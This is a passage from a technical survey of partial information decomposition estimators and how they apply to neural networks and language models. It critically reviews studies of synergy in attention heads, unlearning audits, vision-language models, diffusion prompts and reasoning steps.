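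A RINE decoder that is too weak or overfits the training runs produces this error. Kleinman and colleagues got redundancies as low as −0.22 bits for some recordings from monkeys' motor cortex. Estimates can be negative because an overfitted decoder can predict new runs worse than the overall frequencies would. Subtracting a negative redundancy from a source's total information makes its unique information larger than that total.

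BATCH makes the same error if its search stops early. The union information is then too high, which raises both unique atoms and lowers redundancy and synergy, all by the same amount. If the copula method overestimates unique information, the other atoms are affected in the same way. If the BATCH classifier that receives both sources is too weak, only synergy is too low. Liang and colleagues recommend trying stronger classifiers until the synergy stops increasing.

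The argument assumes that the mutual informations are correct. If the auditor estimates I(X₁;Y) with the same kind of weak decoder, that estimate will also be too low. If it is δ bits too low, the error in U₁ is ε − δ, which can be positive or negative. RINE can also overestimate redundancy. With β = 0 the decoders don't have to agree, and the estimate is the average of the two usable informations, even if the sources have nothing in common. A larger β reduces this error, so an auditor should check that the estimate has stopped falling as β increases.

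Missing inputs can also inflate estimates of unique information, however good the estimator is. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) describes a clinical case in which a chest X-ray's unique diagnostic information was estimated at 5% using only complete records, but 1.8% after reweighting to account for the missing data. A similar problem arises with retrieved text if the software runs a search only for certain kinds of question and the auditor keeps only the runs with search results.

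### Benchmarks

BATCH reproduces the exact BROJA values on logic gates. A harder test by Liang and colleagues has two sources of 100 dimensions each and a yes/no label that depends on features the sources share, features of one source, or features of both. The table shows how many bits of the intended atom each method found. For the CVX results, Liang and colleagues applied clustering and then CVX, a BROJA solver for tables. The Flow-PID figures come from Zhao and colleagues.

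| What the label depends on | Reference value | CVX | BATCH | Flow-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features (redundancy) | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Features of source 1 (unique) | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Features of both (synergy) | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

All three methods find the right type of information but are least accurate on synergy. In the last row, BATCH and Flow-PID also estimate more than 0.1 bits of spurious redundancy.

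The reference values in the table are not exact, so the comparison doesn't settle which estimator is closest to the truth, even though Flow-PID appears to be the most accurate. Liang and colleagues trained models to predict the label, took the best accuracy and converted it into an upper bound on the information. If the best possible accuracy on a balanced yes/no label is 75%, the inputs can provide anything from 0.19 to 0.5 bits, depending on how the errors are distributed. The reference value of 0.58 bits is above that range, while BATCH's estimate of 0.29 bits is within it.

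Results on real data give more reason for doubt. An accuracy of 75% is compatible with 0.19 bits of information about the label, but Zhao and colleagues treat Flow-PID's higher totals as an improvement, pointing out that BATCH often finds under 0.5 bits in datasets where models exceed 75% accuracy. For a dataset that labels video clips as funny or not, Flow-PID gives 1.26 bits from the images and the text, which is more than the 1 bit a two-valued label can carry. BATCH gives 0.21 bits for the same pair.

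The CVX and BATCH estimates differ even more on questions about images, where CVX gives 4.92 bits of synergy and BATCH gives 0.16. Liang and colleagues describe keeping only the questions with yes/no answers, which would make the CVX figure impossible too. They note that synergy ranks highest under both methods. An auditor should probably rely only on that ranking.

Yang and colleagues compared BATCH and CVX with their own estimator, LSMI, which decomposes each run separately. Its redundancy for a run is

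r = min[h(x₁), h(x₂)] − min[h(x₁|y), h(x₂|y)],

where h is the log of 1 over the probability, or over the probability density for continuous data. Classifiers and a density model supply these terms, and the running time hardly depends on the number of classes. On three noisy logic gates, every LSMI estimate was within about 0.01 nats of the BROJA value (1 nat is 1.44 bits), while BATCH was off by as much as 0.09.

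This good match is surprising because LSMI's formula defines a different quantity from BROJA. For OR with exact probabilities, LSMI's formula gives 0.39 nats of redundancy, while BROJA gives 0.215. Either the noise in the test data or the estimator itself must have changed the result.

LSMI has a more serious problem with embeddings, because the density of a continuous vector depends on its units and number of dimensions. If both terms are always larger for the system prompt, each minimum selects the user turn. The redundancy then equals all the information the user turn provides, so the user turn has no unique information, regardless of its content. Yang and colleagues' results on videos with sound are consistent with this. In all nine models they tested, LSMI gave one of the two sources 0.000 nats of unique information, whereas BATCH gave that source more unique information than the other.

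### Summaries chosen to preserve the interaction

Lyu and colleagues note that estimators for non-Gaussian continuous data mostly handle only two sources. Hourican and colleagues handle more by keeping one source unchanged and compressing all the others into a single variable with a few categories, which makes the two-source table small enough to fill. They call the method ePID, for embedding-based PID, although an "embedding" here is a category label rather than a vector.

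The study compared 13 ways of compressing the other sources on 50 artificial systems modelled on a depression questionnaire, with 600,000 samples from each. The systems had three to five sources, few enough to calculate the full decomposition and check the estimates against it. The best method repeatedly merges the categories that are most alike and limits the loss of conditional information to 5%. Its synergy estimates correlated with the true values at 0.92.

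Conditioning on the other source matters because a variable can be informative only in combination with that source. In the cooking and coding chatbot, the subject of the question carries no information about refusal by itself, so a summary of the user turn that only had to predict refusal could discard the subject, and the synergy would be lost before the decomposition began. The method of Hourican and colleagues would preserve the subject because it keeps what is informative once the other source is known.

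In real questionnaires, synergy made up 6–9% of the information between depression symptoms, while 45% of the source pairs in an empathy questionnaire were mainly synergistic. These figures use the minimum rule, which gives the largest synergy that nonnegative atoms allow, although Hourican and colleagues say that it may underestimate synergy.

The method has not been tested on text. An auditor would first have to summarise the embeddings as categories, and should choose that summary on one set of runs and calculate the atoms on another. Otherwise the summary can fit accidental patterns in the refusals and make the prompt look more informative than it is.

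## What decomposition has found inside networks

The sources in a decomposition can also be parts of a network, such as neurons, attention heads or hidden representations (the lists of numbers a network computes between its input and output). The equations stay the same, but the results then describe how the network stores and combines information.

### Neurons during training

Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, followed pairs of neurons while small networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. They trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines, networks whose neurons switch on or off at random with probabilities that depend on the input. Each had 20 hidden neurons. They used two of these neurons as the sources, the digit's label as the target, and I-min as the redundancy measure. They averaged the results over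 many pairs and subtracted the amounts they found in shuffled data.

Early in training, most of the information a pair of neurons carried about the digit was redundant. Unique information later overtook redundancy as the neurons specialised. Synergy and the joint information rose throughout. About half the neurons lost information about the digit from the middle of training onwards, even though the network kept improving. Tax and colleagues have no firm explanation for this, but suggest that those neurons may have come to rely more on synergy.

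I-min can count independent neurons as redundant, so the size of the early redundancy is doubtful. The change from redundant to unique information is more credible, because two other measures, BROJA and the common change in surprisal, gave the same pattern. But the change came very early in training, and the study found nothing unusual in the long period of slow improvement that followed.

Tax and colleagues also compared fully trained networks with between 20 and 500 hidden neurons. As network size increased, the error rate fell from about 20% to about 5%, but each neuron carried less information about the digit. For a given size of neuron group, synergy's share of the group's information peaked at a particular network size, which was larger for larger groups. Studying pairs of neurons may therefore miss more in a large network than in a small one.

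Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used all the neurons in a layer as sources. They summarised the lattice in one number, representational complexity, which is the average number of neurons that an observer has to see together to get a piece of information about the label. Each atom counts according to the smallest group in its label, so {3}{12} counts as 1, {12}{13}{23} as 2 and {123} as 3. The complexity is

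C = Σ m(α) atom(α) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y),

where m(α) is the size of that smallest group. In networks that classified digits or small photographs, C fell during training and from each hidden layer to the next. The label became easier to read from a few neurons at a time. For layers too large for a full decomposition, Ehrlich and colleagues sampled neurons or merged them into groups.

The value of C depends on the redundancy measure, and this study used shared exclusions. If the target is the exclusive-or of two neurons, any nonnegative decomposition gives C = 2. Shared exclusions counts only part of the target's one bit of information as synergy, as with the cooking and coding chatbot, and gives C = 1.415. A value below 2 therefore doesn't mean that any neuron is informative on its own.

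Each neuron in this study's networks could take only a few activation levels. Ehrlich and colleagues explain that in an ordinary network without randomness, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations, so a layer's exact activations identify the input and therefore the label. This makes the layer's mutual information with the label equal to the label's full entropy, whatever the network has learned. Some earlier researchers binned the activations afterwards and got values that changed during training, but those values describe how the activations cluster. When the network itself computes with only a few levels, it does lose information, and mutual information can measure the loss.

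### Networks that learn several tasks

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning*, studied networks with one or two layers of about ten neurons. They took two neurons in one layer as the sources and the whole next layer as the target. They used the minimum rule and reported each atom as a share of the joint information.

Proca and colleagues trained some networks to copy one input bit and others to compute the exclusive-or of two. They then removed neurons one at a time. Removing the most synergistic neurons first damaged performance more than removing the least synergistic first, especially for the exclusive-or. Training some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons, increased their redundancy. The copying networks could then lose more than half of their neurons before performance suffered, but the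 exclusive-or networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons.

In a simulated 3D environment, synergy rose when an agent moved from a two-bit exclusive-or task to a three-bit one, even though it never fully learned the harder task. Synergy didn't rise when the new tasks only required the agent to walk further. In a third experiment, networks learned pairs of decision tasks. Synergy was highest when the two tasks used different sets of inputs and the networks practised them in alternation, so they had to retain both. Networks that learned one task and then the other partly forgot the first and had less synergy.

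Across these experiments, synergy increased when a network had to combine more inputs, rather than whenever it learned something new. However, the networks were tiny, and the check on the redundancy measure was weak. Proca and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated their analyses with I-min, but I-min has the same fault as the minimum rule on the two-bit copy. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking with a measure from a different family that could give a different result.

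### The "synergistic core"

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (January 2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues applied a similar method to language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and to DeepSeek V2 Lite. The units were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. In the DeepSeek model, they were experts, sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens.

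The models answered 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to requests for stories. For each of the 100 tokens in a response, the researchers recorded the length (L2 norm) of every head's output vector. This gave one number per head per token. They then took two heads at a time and decomposed the information that the pair's current norms provide about the same pair's norms at the next token:

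I(X₁,X₂ now; X₁,X₂ next).

The decomposition has sixteen atoms because there are two targets as well as two sources. Each atom pairs a way of holding information now (redundantly, uniquely in one head or the other, or synergistically) with a way of holding it at the next token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used only two atoms, one for information that is synergistic at both times (here called persistent synergy) and one for information that is redundant at both times (persistent redundancy). Riedl and Rosas report that this study used the minimum rule, although the study's own methods section gives the formula for I-min. Proca and colleagues note that the minimum rule and I-min are very similar for Gaussian data.

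For each head, the researchers averaged synergy and redundancy over all the pairs that include it. They then ranked the heads by each average and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. Scores were highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late layers. The researchers call the middle layers a synergistic core and compare it to a similar pattern in the human brain.

When the analysis was repeated on versions of Pythia-1B saved during training, the scores from the earliest versions had no clear pattern across layers, and the peak in the middle layers appeared gradually. This is good evidence that the pattern comes from training rather than from the architecture, at least in that model.

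Three experiments tested whether the high-scoring heads matter:

- **Removal.** The researchers switched off heads in order of their score and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model on the same text. The probabilities changed more than when they removed heads in random order. The same was true of experts.
- **Noise.** They added random noise to the weights of the 25% of heads with the highest scores. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell further than when they added noise to random heads. Noise in the most redundant heads did the least damage.
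- **Fine-tuning.** They trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half gave higher MATH accuracy than training a random half (Hedges' g ≈ 1.4) or the most redundant half (g ≈ 5.0). With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference.

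Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread between runs. A value of 5.0 means that the two sets of runs hardly overlapped, but it doesn't measure how many more problems the better models solved.

### Does the ranking measure synergy?

The claim is that heads in the middle layers integrate information. If two heads are independent and each head's norm provides 0.5 bits about its own next value, the pair's current norms provide 1 bit about their next norms. Ordinarily, we would count this as 0.5 bits unique to each head.

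With two targets, the minimum rule sets redundancy to the smallest mutual information between any group of current norms and any group of next norms. Subtracting upwards through the lattice, as in the three-source case, gives these sixteen atoms in bits:

| Held now | Next: redundant | Next: unique to head 1 | Next: unique to head 2 | Next: synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
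| Unique to head 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unique to head 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Synergistic | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The persistent synergy is 1 bit, as much as the pair provides in total, and the persistent redundancy is zero. The minimum rule again causes this through the same flaw it has with the two-bit copy, here counting 0.5 bits about the pair's future as redundant. A measure that gave zero redundancy would leave only the two unique atoms.

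A head can therefore get a high score because its norm is predictable from one token to the next and unrelated to the norms of other heads. The middle layers may contain many such heads. We can't determine from the observed pattern whether those heads also combine information.

A null model could help if it paired one head's norms from one response with another head's norms from a different response. This would keep each head's own pattern over time but remove any interaction between the heads. Shuffling the tokens would not be enough, because it would also destroy each head's relation to its own past, and the two unrelated heads would still look synergistic by comparison. Riedl and Rosas say that pairwise rankings of this kind need a null model, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report neither a null model nor a second redundancy measure.

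Using ranks is also a problem, because some heads would rank higher for synergy than for redundancy even if every pair of heads had ten times as much redundancy as synergy. The scores can show that middle layers are more synergistic than other layers by this measure, but they can't support the study's claim that synergy dominates there.

Norms also omit most of what a head does. If a head writes one vector when the model is about to refuse and a different vector of the same length when the model is about to answer, the head's norm stays constant. The researchers acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

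The removal and noise experiments don't rely on any of this, and they show that the score predicts which heads matter, but not why. High-scoring heads are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas the randomly chosen heads come from every layer, so the damage may be due to the layer rather than to synergy. Comparing high- and low-scoring heads within the same layer would separate the two explanations.

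The fine-tuning result has a similar limitation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning benefits from the synergistic heads because it promotes generalisation, while supervised fine-tuning promotes memorisation. But the two methods also used different training data, and the experiment covered one small model and one subject.

### Emergence and synergy

Riedl and Rosas use the synergistic core as one of their main examples in a broader argument about emergence. Researchers often call a capability emergent when it seems to be more than the sum of a system's parts, but they mean different things by this. Riedl and Rosas propose a common requirement that the parts carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. This would make claims of emergence testable, and it wouldn't depend on a model's size or how a benchmark is scored.

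One of their tests, emergence capacity, checks whether pairs of parts have synergistic information about their own joint future. The two unrelated heads pass with 0.5 bits of synergy under the minimum rule but have none under BROJA, so the test's strictness depends on the redundancy measure.

Another test requires the researcher to choose a variable V that describes the whole system, such as a group's total error. It compares how well V predicts its own future with how well the parts predict it:

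Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next), summing over all parts k.

A positive value suggests synergy. If V is the pair of norms, the unrelated heads correctly get 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. However, the test can miss synergy when the parts are redundant, because it subtracts shared information once for every part. If V is a bit that never changes during a run and ten parts each contain a copy of it, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat a negative value as inconclusive.

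The requirement seems reasonable, because if each part alone gives the same information about an outcome as the whole, it is hard to see what has emerged. But the synergistic-core study doesn't quite test it, because its target is the heads' next norms rather than a task-relevant outcome such as whether the answer is correct. Riedl and Rosas nonetheless call the core causally necessary for capabilities that require integration. The experiments support only the weaker claim that models do worse at mathematics when those heads are damaged. Rosas is an author of both papers.

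Synergy also needn't improve performance. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten language-model agents tried to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target. The groups passed both tests. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups did better when they had both.

### Auditing what a model has forgotten

The unlearning audit addresses a narrower question and has a clearer target. Unlearning methods change a trained model so it no longer reflects particular training data, for example after someone asks a company to delete their personal information. A model may stop repeating the data while its internal representations still contain traces of it.

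*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* compares a model before and after unlearning. The two sources are the original and altered models' final-layer representations of the same text, and the target is whether that text belongs to the data the model was supposed to forget. Information unique to the original model counts as unlearned. Redundant information counts as residual knowledge because it is still available after unlearning.

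The audit estimated redundancy with RINE, which trains two decoders to make matching predictions. Here the decoders were logistic regressions, so they could find only information that a simple linear rule can extract. The main test used fictional author profiles. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, in bits:

| Unlearning method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
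| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining without the data | not reported | 0.002 | – |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, left the most residual knowledge. RMU, which changes the model's internal representations directly, left less than any other approximate method. The order was the same for Gemma and Qwen models.

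Residual knowledge was almost zero in the retrained model, a control that had never trained on the forgotten profiles. If the decoder could identify those profiles from their wording alone, residual knowledge would have been high in this model too.

The unlearned and residual amounts should add up to the information in the original model's representation, which is the same for every unlearning method, but their sum (last column) ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. If the correct total were 0.89, subtracting the residual amount for gradient ascent would give 0.48 bits removed rather than 0.22. The unlearned amounts are therefore unreliable, although the residual amounts don't depend on this subtraction.

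According to the paper, RINE gives a lower bound, so a high residual figure is definite evidence that information remains. This holds only if the penalty for disagreement was large enough to make the decoders agree.

Models with more residual knowledge also tended to be more vulnerable to later recovery of the forgotten data, which gives the measurement some support independent of the decomposition.

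The two decoders can also help at the time of use. If they give probabilities p₁ and p₂ that a question concerns forgotten data, the risk score is

½ (p₁ + p₂) (1 − |p₁ − p₂|).

The score is high only when both probabilities are high and close together. It is 0.82 when p₁ = 0.92 and p₂ = 0.85, but 0.12 when p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.17, because in the second case the altered model's representation no longer identifies the question. When the Llama model declined to answer high-risk questions after RMU, its forget quality (how closely it resembles a model trained without the data) rose from 0.72 to 0.83, and its general usefulness score fell from 0.51 to 0.49.

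### From heads to prompts

These methods can show where a network holds information about a label, whether several neurons hold the same information, and whether any of it remains after the model is changed. Combined with experiments that remove parts of the network, they can help find the components that a task depends on. They don't show which part of a prompt the model's output depended on, because an attention head's output can mix information from every part of the prompt.

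In the cooking and coding chatbot, refusal is fully synergistic between the system prompt and the user's question. Suppose two heads in a late layer each record whether the question is on topic. Either head then predicts refusal perfectly, so the heads have 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy, even though the system prompt and the question still have 1 bit of synergy.

Heads can also have synergy when the inputs have none. Suppose a chatbot refuses half the time, and the user turn alone determines when. One head is active when the message is formal, which is also half the time and is unrelated to refusal. A second head is active when either the message is formal or the chatbot will refuse, but not both. Neither head alone predicts refusal, but the two together determine it, so they have 1 bit of synergy. An auditor who concluded from this that the system prompt and the user turn had combined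 would be wrong, because the user turn uniquely provides the whole bit.

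## Decomposing outputs by input channel

Attributing a model's behaviour to its inputs requires a decomposition with the inputs as sources and the model's own output as the target. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* comes closest to this. It covers 26 models that answer questions about images. The sources are the image and the question, and the target is the answer the model chooses from a fixed list. The decomposition does not use the correct answers.

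### Images and questions

The study uses four sets of questions. MMBench tests general visual reasoning, POPE asks whether an object is in the picture, Reefknot asks how objects are related, and PMC-VQA asks about medical images. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Average the embeddings of all the image tokens into one vector and those of all the text tokens into another. These two vectors are the sources.
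2. Run the model with both inputs, then with noise in place of the image embeddings, then with noise in place of the text embeddings. In each dimension, the noise has the same mean and spread as real embeddings of that kind.
3. Take the probability the model gives to each answer option and rescale these so that they add up to 1. If the options score less than 0.3 in total before rescaling, assume that the model has no preference. Otherwise, rescaling could turn tiny probabilities into an apparently confident answer.
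4. Give BATCH the two vectors and the three sets of probabilities. BATCH normally trains three classifiers to supply these probabilities, but here they come from the model itself.

Redundancy and the information unique to the image were mostly small, so the researchers focused on synergy and the information unique to the question. Synergy made up a larger share on MMBench and POPE than on the other two datasets. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models, where 1 means two rankings agree exactly.

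| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Information unique to the question and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.194 | 0.809 |
| POPE | 0.742 | −0.009 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.400 |

On MMBench and POPE, the models with more synergy were clearly more accurate. The relationship was weaker on PMC-VQA and not statistically significant on Reefknot. Model families differed consistently, with Qwen-VL and InternVL models having relatively high synergy and Gemma 3 and Cambrian models having more information unique to the question.

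The researchers also retrained LLaVA-1.5 and decomposed its answers at eight points during training. Synergy stayed low in the first stage, which trains only the component connecting the image encoder to the language model. It rose in the second stage, when the language model itself learned from questions about images. The model may have learned to combine its inputs at that point. But because of the no-preference rule, synergy could also be low in a model that had not yet learned to answer in the required format.

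### Is removing the image an independent check?

The last column of the table is the study's main evidence that synergy measures something real. Models with more synergy lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image. But both quantities compare a model's answers with and without the image, so we should expect them to be related.

With noise in place of the text, the model can't see the question or the answer options, so it has no basis for choosing a letter, whatever the image shows. In a Reefknot example from the study, all four models shown gave each option a probability of 0.25 from the image alone. If that were true across a whole dataset, the image alone would provide no information about the answer. Redundancy and the information unique to the image would both be zero, which leaves

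S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₂;Y),

where X₁ is the image and X₂ the question. Synergy would then be the information gained by adding the image, and the loss of accuracy is another way to measure the same gain. Any use of the image would count as synergy, because a picture can't point to option B until the text says what option B is.

The study's robustness tests suggest that the estimates depend almost entirely on the answer probabilities. In four models, summarising the embeddings differently changed the synergy estimate on MMBench by at most 0.007 bits. POPE had substantial redundancy, so it doesn't fit this simplified account exactly.

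The way answers were scored may raise the correlations further. A response counted as correct only if its first token was the right letter, so a model that replies in full sentences, as some of the older ones did, scores close to zero with or without the image. Its answer options may also fall below the 0.3 threshold, which would give it no synergy. Such a model would be near the bottom of both rankings because of its answer format.

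In one of the study's examples, the decomposition finds no synergy even though the image changes the answer. Gemma 3 strongly favours Vermont when it has only the question and correctly identifies Massachusetts when it also has the map. The researchers describe this as the image overriding a language bias, but an auditor would still want to know that the image determined the answer.

The formula misses this because it compares how much information the two sets of predictions carry, not whether the predictions agree. Suppose a model always picks one of four options with certainty, but picks a different one when given the image. If the answers are spread evenly over the options in both cases, each set carries 2 bits. The difference is zero, even though the image changed every answer. The true I(X₂;Y) measures how well the question predicts the answer the model gives with the image present,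 while the run with noise measures how well the question determines the answer the model gives without it.

The study reports three limitations. It can't cover open-ended responses because it uses BATCH. Noise only approximates a missing input. The atoms are correlational, so they don't establish how a model reached its answer.

### Words in an image prompt

In *DiffusionPID*, Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024) decompose the influence of two words in a prompt on each part of a generated image. They mainly study Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model that produces images by removing noise step by step. To measure a word's influence, they add noise to an image and compare the noise that the model predicts with and without the word. They add up the differences over many noise levels, and a larger total for a part of the image means that the word provides more information about that part.

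This is a pointwise decomposition, so it can describe a single image. It uses Finn and Lizier's measure, which has the same form as LSMI's formula. Redundancy is the smaller of the two words' h(w) values minus the smaller of their h(w|x) values. h(w) is the negative log of the probability that BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, assigns to the word, and h(w|x) is h(w) minus the information that the word provides about image region x.

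As with LSMI, both minimums can come from the same source, which here is the more common word. Suppose "male" has an h of 5 bits and provides 2 bits about the image, while "surgeon" has an h of 12 bits and provides 3. Then h(w|x) is 3 bits for "male" and 9 for "surgeon", so redundancy is 5 − 3 = 2 bits. All the information from "male" counts as redundant, even if the two words affect the image in unrelated ways.

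This makes the study's results on bias hard to interpret. Zawar and colleagues paired 188 occupations with "male" and "female" and rescaled the redundancies to lie between 0 and 1. The redundancy for "doctor" was 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female", while for "babysitter" it was 0.240 and 0.531. They conclude that the model has learned gender stereotypes, which may well be true. But if the gender words are much more common than the occupations, the figures measure only how strongly each gender word affects the image. Generating many images of "a doctor" and counting the men and women would be a more direct test.

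The paper's test of removing words is more convincing. If a word has high redundancy and little unique information, deleting it should barely change the image. In one example, deleting "mouse" from a prompt that also mentioned a laptop left the image almost the same, whereas deleting "laptop" changed it drastically. Attention maps and ordinary mutual information both highlighted "mouse" strongly, which wrongly implied that removing it would matter. An auditor needs this kind of prediction, but the paper supports it with example images rather than a success rate.

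Synergy was useful for studying words with several meanings. It was high between "baseball" and "bat" when the model drew the sports equipment, but low between "coworker" and "mole" when the model drew the animal instead of a spy. The experiments cover only two words or phrases at a time, and the method requires access to the model's internal predictions.

### Retrieved documents

In *RAG-GNN*, Hays and Richardson (2026) include retrieved documents as a source, but their target is a protein's function, sorted into 14 categories, rather than a language model's output. They studied 379 proteins involved in cancer. A neural network gives each protein an embedding based on which other proteins it interacts with. The system uses this embedding to retrieve ten documents from a collection of 1,895, then merges the interaction and document information into one embedding.

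| Component | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Shared by the network and the documents | 95.6% |
| Unique to the network | 0.1% |
| Unique to the documents | 6.2% |
| Synergy | 0.4% |

The shares add up to 102.3%. Hays and Richardson used the minimum rule, which should leave one source with no unique information. Both unique shares can still be positive because they are averages over 200 resamples of the data, and the less informative source may differ between resamples.

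In each resample, the shared and unique amounts add up to the information from the more informative source. On average this comes to 101.9% of the total. If the total were the information in both sources together, no resample could exceed 100%, so averaging doesn't explain the excess. But Hays and Richardson define the total as the information in the merged embedding, and merging can lose information. Synergy found by subtraction would then be negative in some resamples. Replacing those negative values with zero would push the sum of the shared, unique and synergistic amounts above 100%. This is consistent with the reported confidence interval for synergy, which starts at exactly zero.

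The 6.2% unique to the documents is also doubtful. With a fixed collection, the network embedding determines which documents the system retrieves. The documents therefore can't add information about the protein's function beyond what the embedding contains, so their unique information and synergy should both be zero. The positive figure may be a sampling error, or the documents may present the same information in a form that the estimator can use more easily. The shared figure is high partly because training is designed to bring the network and document embeddings closer together.

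A simpler test showed something about the documents' role that the four shares could not. Hays and Richardson measured how well proteins with the same function clustered together, using a score where higher is better. The score was −0.154 without retrieved documents and −0.103 with them, and it was still −0.103 when they shuffled the documents between proteins. The documents improved the clustering, but it didn't matter which protein got which documents.

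### Steps in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate steps and then use them as input when producing the final answer. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use PID to find repetitive steps. Their method, SLIDER, treats the current step as one source, all the earlier steps as the other, and the final answer as the target.

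One piece of reasoning gives only one sample, so SLIDER asks another language model to rewrite the problem and its solution with different numbers, up to 50 times. It converts the steps and answers to embeddings, sorts each kind into 10 clusters, and calculates the BROJA atoms from the resulting table. The score for a step is

R − η max(U, S),

where U is the information unique to the current step and η is a weight of at least 1. A positive score marks the step as repetitive. In one example, a model works out how many hours a runner spends running each week by dividing the weekly distance by the speed. It then checks the result by calculating the hours per day and multiplying by five. SLIDER marks this second calculation as repetitive.

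Fifty samples are very few for a table with 10 × 10 × 10 cells, which would need more than 4,000 by Lorenz and colleagues' rule of thumb. So few samples would inflate the synergy estimate and make SLIDER miss some repetition. Even with 1,000 samples of one problem, increasing the number of clusters from 10 to 20 raised synergy at the fourth step from 0.12 to 0.34 and redundancy from 0.36 to 0.50.

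Halder and colleagues tested the score on PRMBench, a dataset in which annotators have marked redundant steps. SLIDER classified 61.9% of steps correctly, compared with 51.6% for a method based on the similarity of embeddings and 48.4% for one based on how much each step reduced the model's uncertainty.

The score for a whole piece of reasoning is the number of repetitive steps in it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between this score and reasoning length was 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. On harder competition problems, the correlations were 0.75, 0.89 and 0.82, respectively.

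A count of repetitive steps tends to grow with length even if longer reasoning is no more repetitive. If every step after the first had a 30% chance of a positive score, the average count would be 0.9 for four steps and 2.7 for ten. SLIDER limits this effect for the two open models, QwQ and DeepSeek, by regrouping longer reasoning into at most ten steps, so the count can't exceed nine. Still, the share of steps that are repetitive would better show whether longer reasoning is more repetitive.

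The correlations are also based on averages. For GSM8K, the researchers sorted 1,000 problems by reasoning length into 50 groups and compared the group averages. This removes most of the variation between responses of similar length, so the correlation for individual responses is probably lower. The competition set has only 30 problems. The researchers excluded any that one of the models got wrong and sorted the rest into seven groups.

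Halder and colleagues then used the count to choose training data. For each of 1,000 problems they had one solution from QwQ and one from DeepSeek, and they varied how often they chose the more repetitive one. A smaller model trained on the less repetitive solutions used fewer tokens, while its accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. Since the less repetitive solutions also tended to be shorter, choosing the shorter solution might have worked just as well.

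SLIDER's results describe the text of the reasoning, but they don't show which steps the model relied on. A different language model rewrote the solutions, and the experiments don't test whether the original model would change its answer if a step were missing. The GSM8K solutions in the length comparison were all correct, so they don't show how often a repeated calculation catches a mistake.

### Observed and interventional contributions

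Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, use small examples to show when a decomposition of observed data disagrees with an experiment. They ask which application features account for a difference in admission decisions between, for example, men and women. They measure this disparity as the mutual information between gender and the decision.

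If the auditor can run the decision system, they can hold a feature constant and measure how much the disparity changes. If they have only records of past decisions, Dutta and colleagues propose using BROJA to measure how much information about gender is redundant between the feature and the decision. Both methods average a feature's contribution over the possible orders in which features could be added. The table gives the contributions of two features in bits.

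| Example | Disparity | By intervention | By redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical test scores, both related to gender. The decision uses only the first | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| The first score mixes gender and ability, and the second shows ability alone. The decision subtracts the second from the first | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| The first feature is gender and the second is ability. The decision is their exclusive-or | 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |

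In the first example, intervention identifies the score that the system used. Redundancy divides the disparity equally because the records can't distinguish the two scores. Dutta and colleagues argue that this equal division can still be useful. If the university dropped the first score and retrained its system on the second, the disparity would remain, and the university would not have learned this from an explanation that gave the second score no contribution.

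In the second example, ability is unrelated to gender, but it lets the system recover gender from the first score. Both methods assign some of the responsibility to ability.

Redundancy can also show that the recorded features don't explain all of the disparity. If the decision contains information about gender that is unique relative to all the features together, something else must have contributed, such as the judgement of a human reviewer. The researchers demonstrated the redundancy method on 10,000 artificial admissions records that included a manual evaluation, but not on real decisions.

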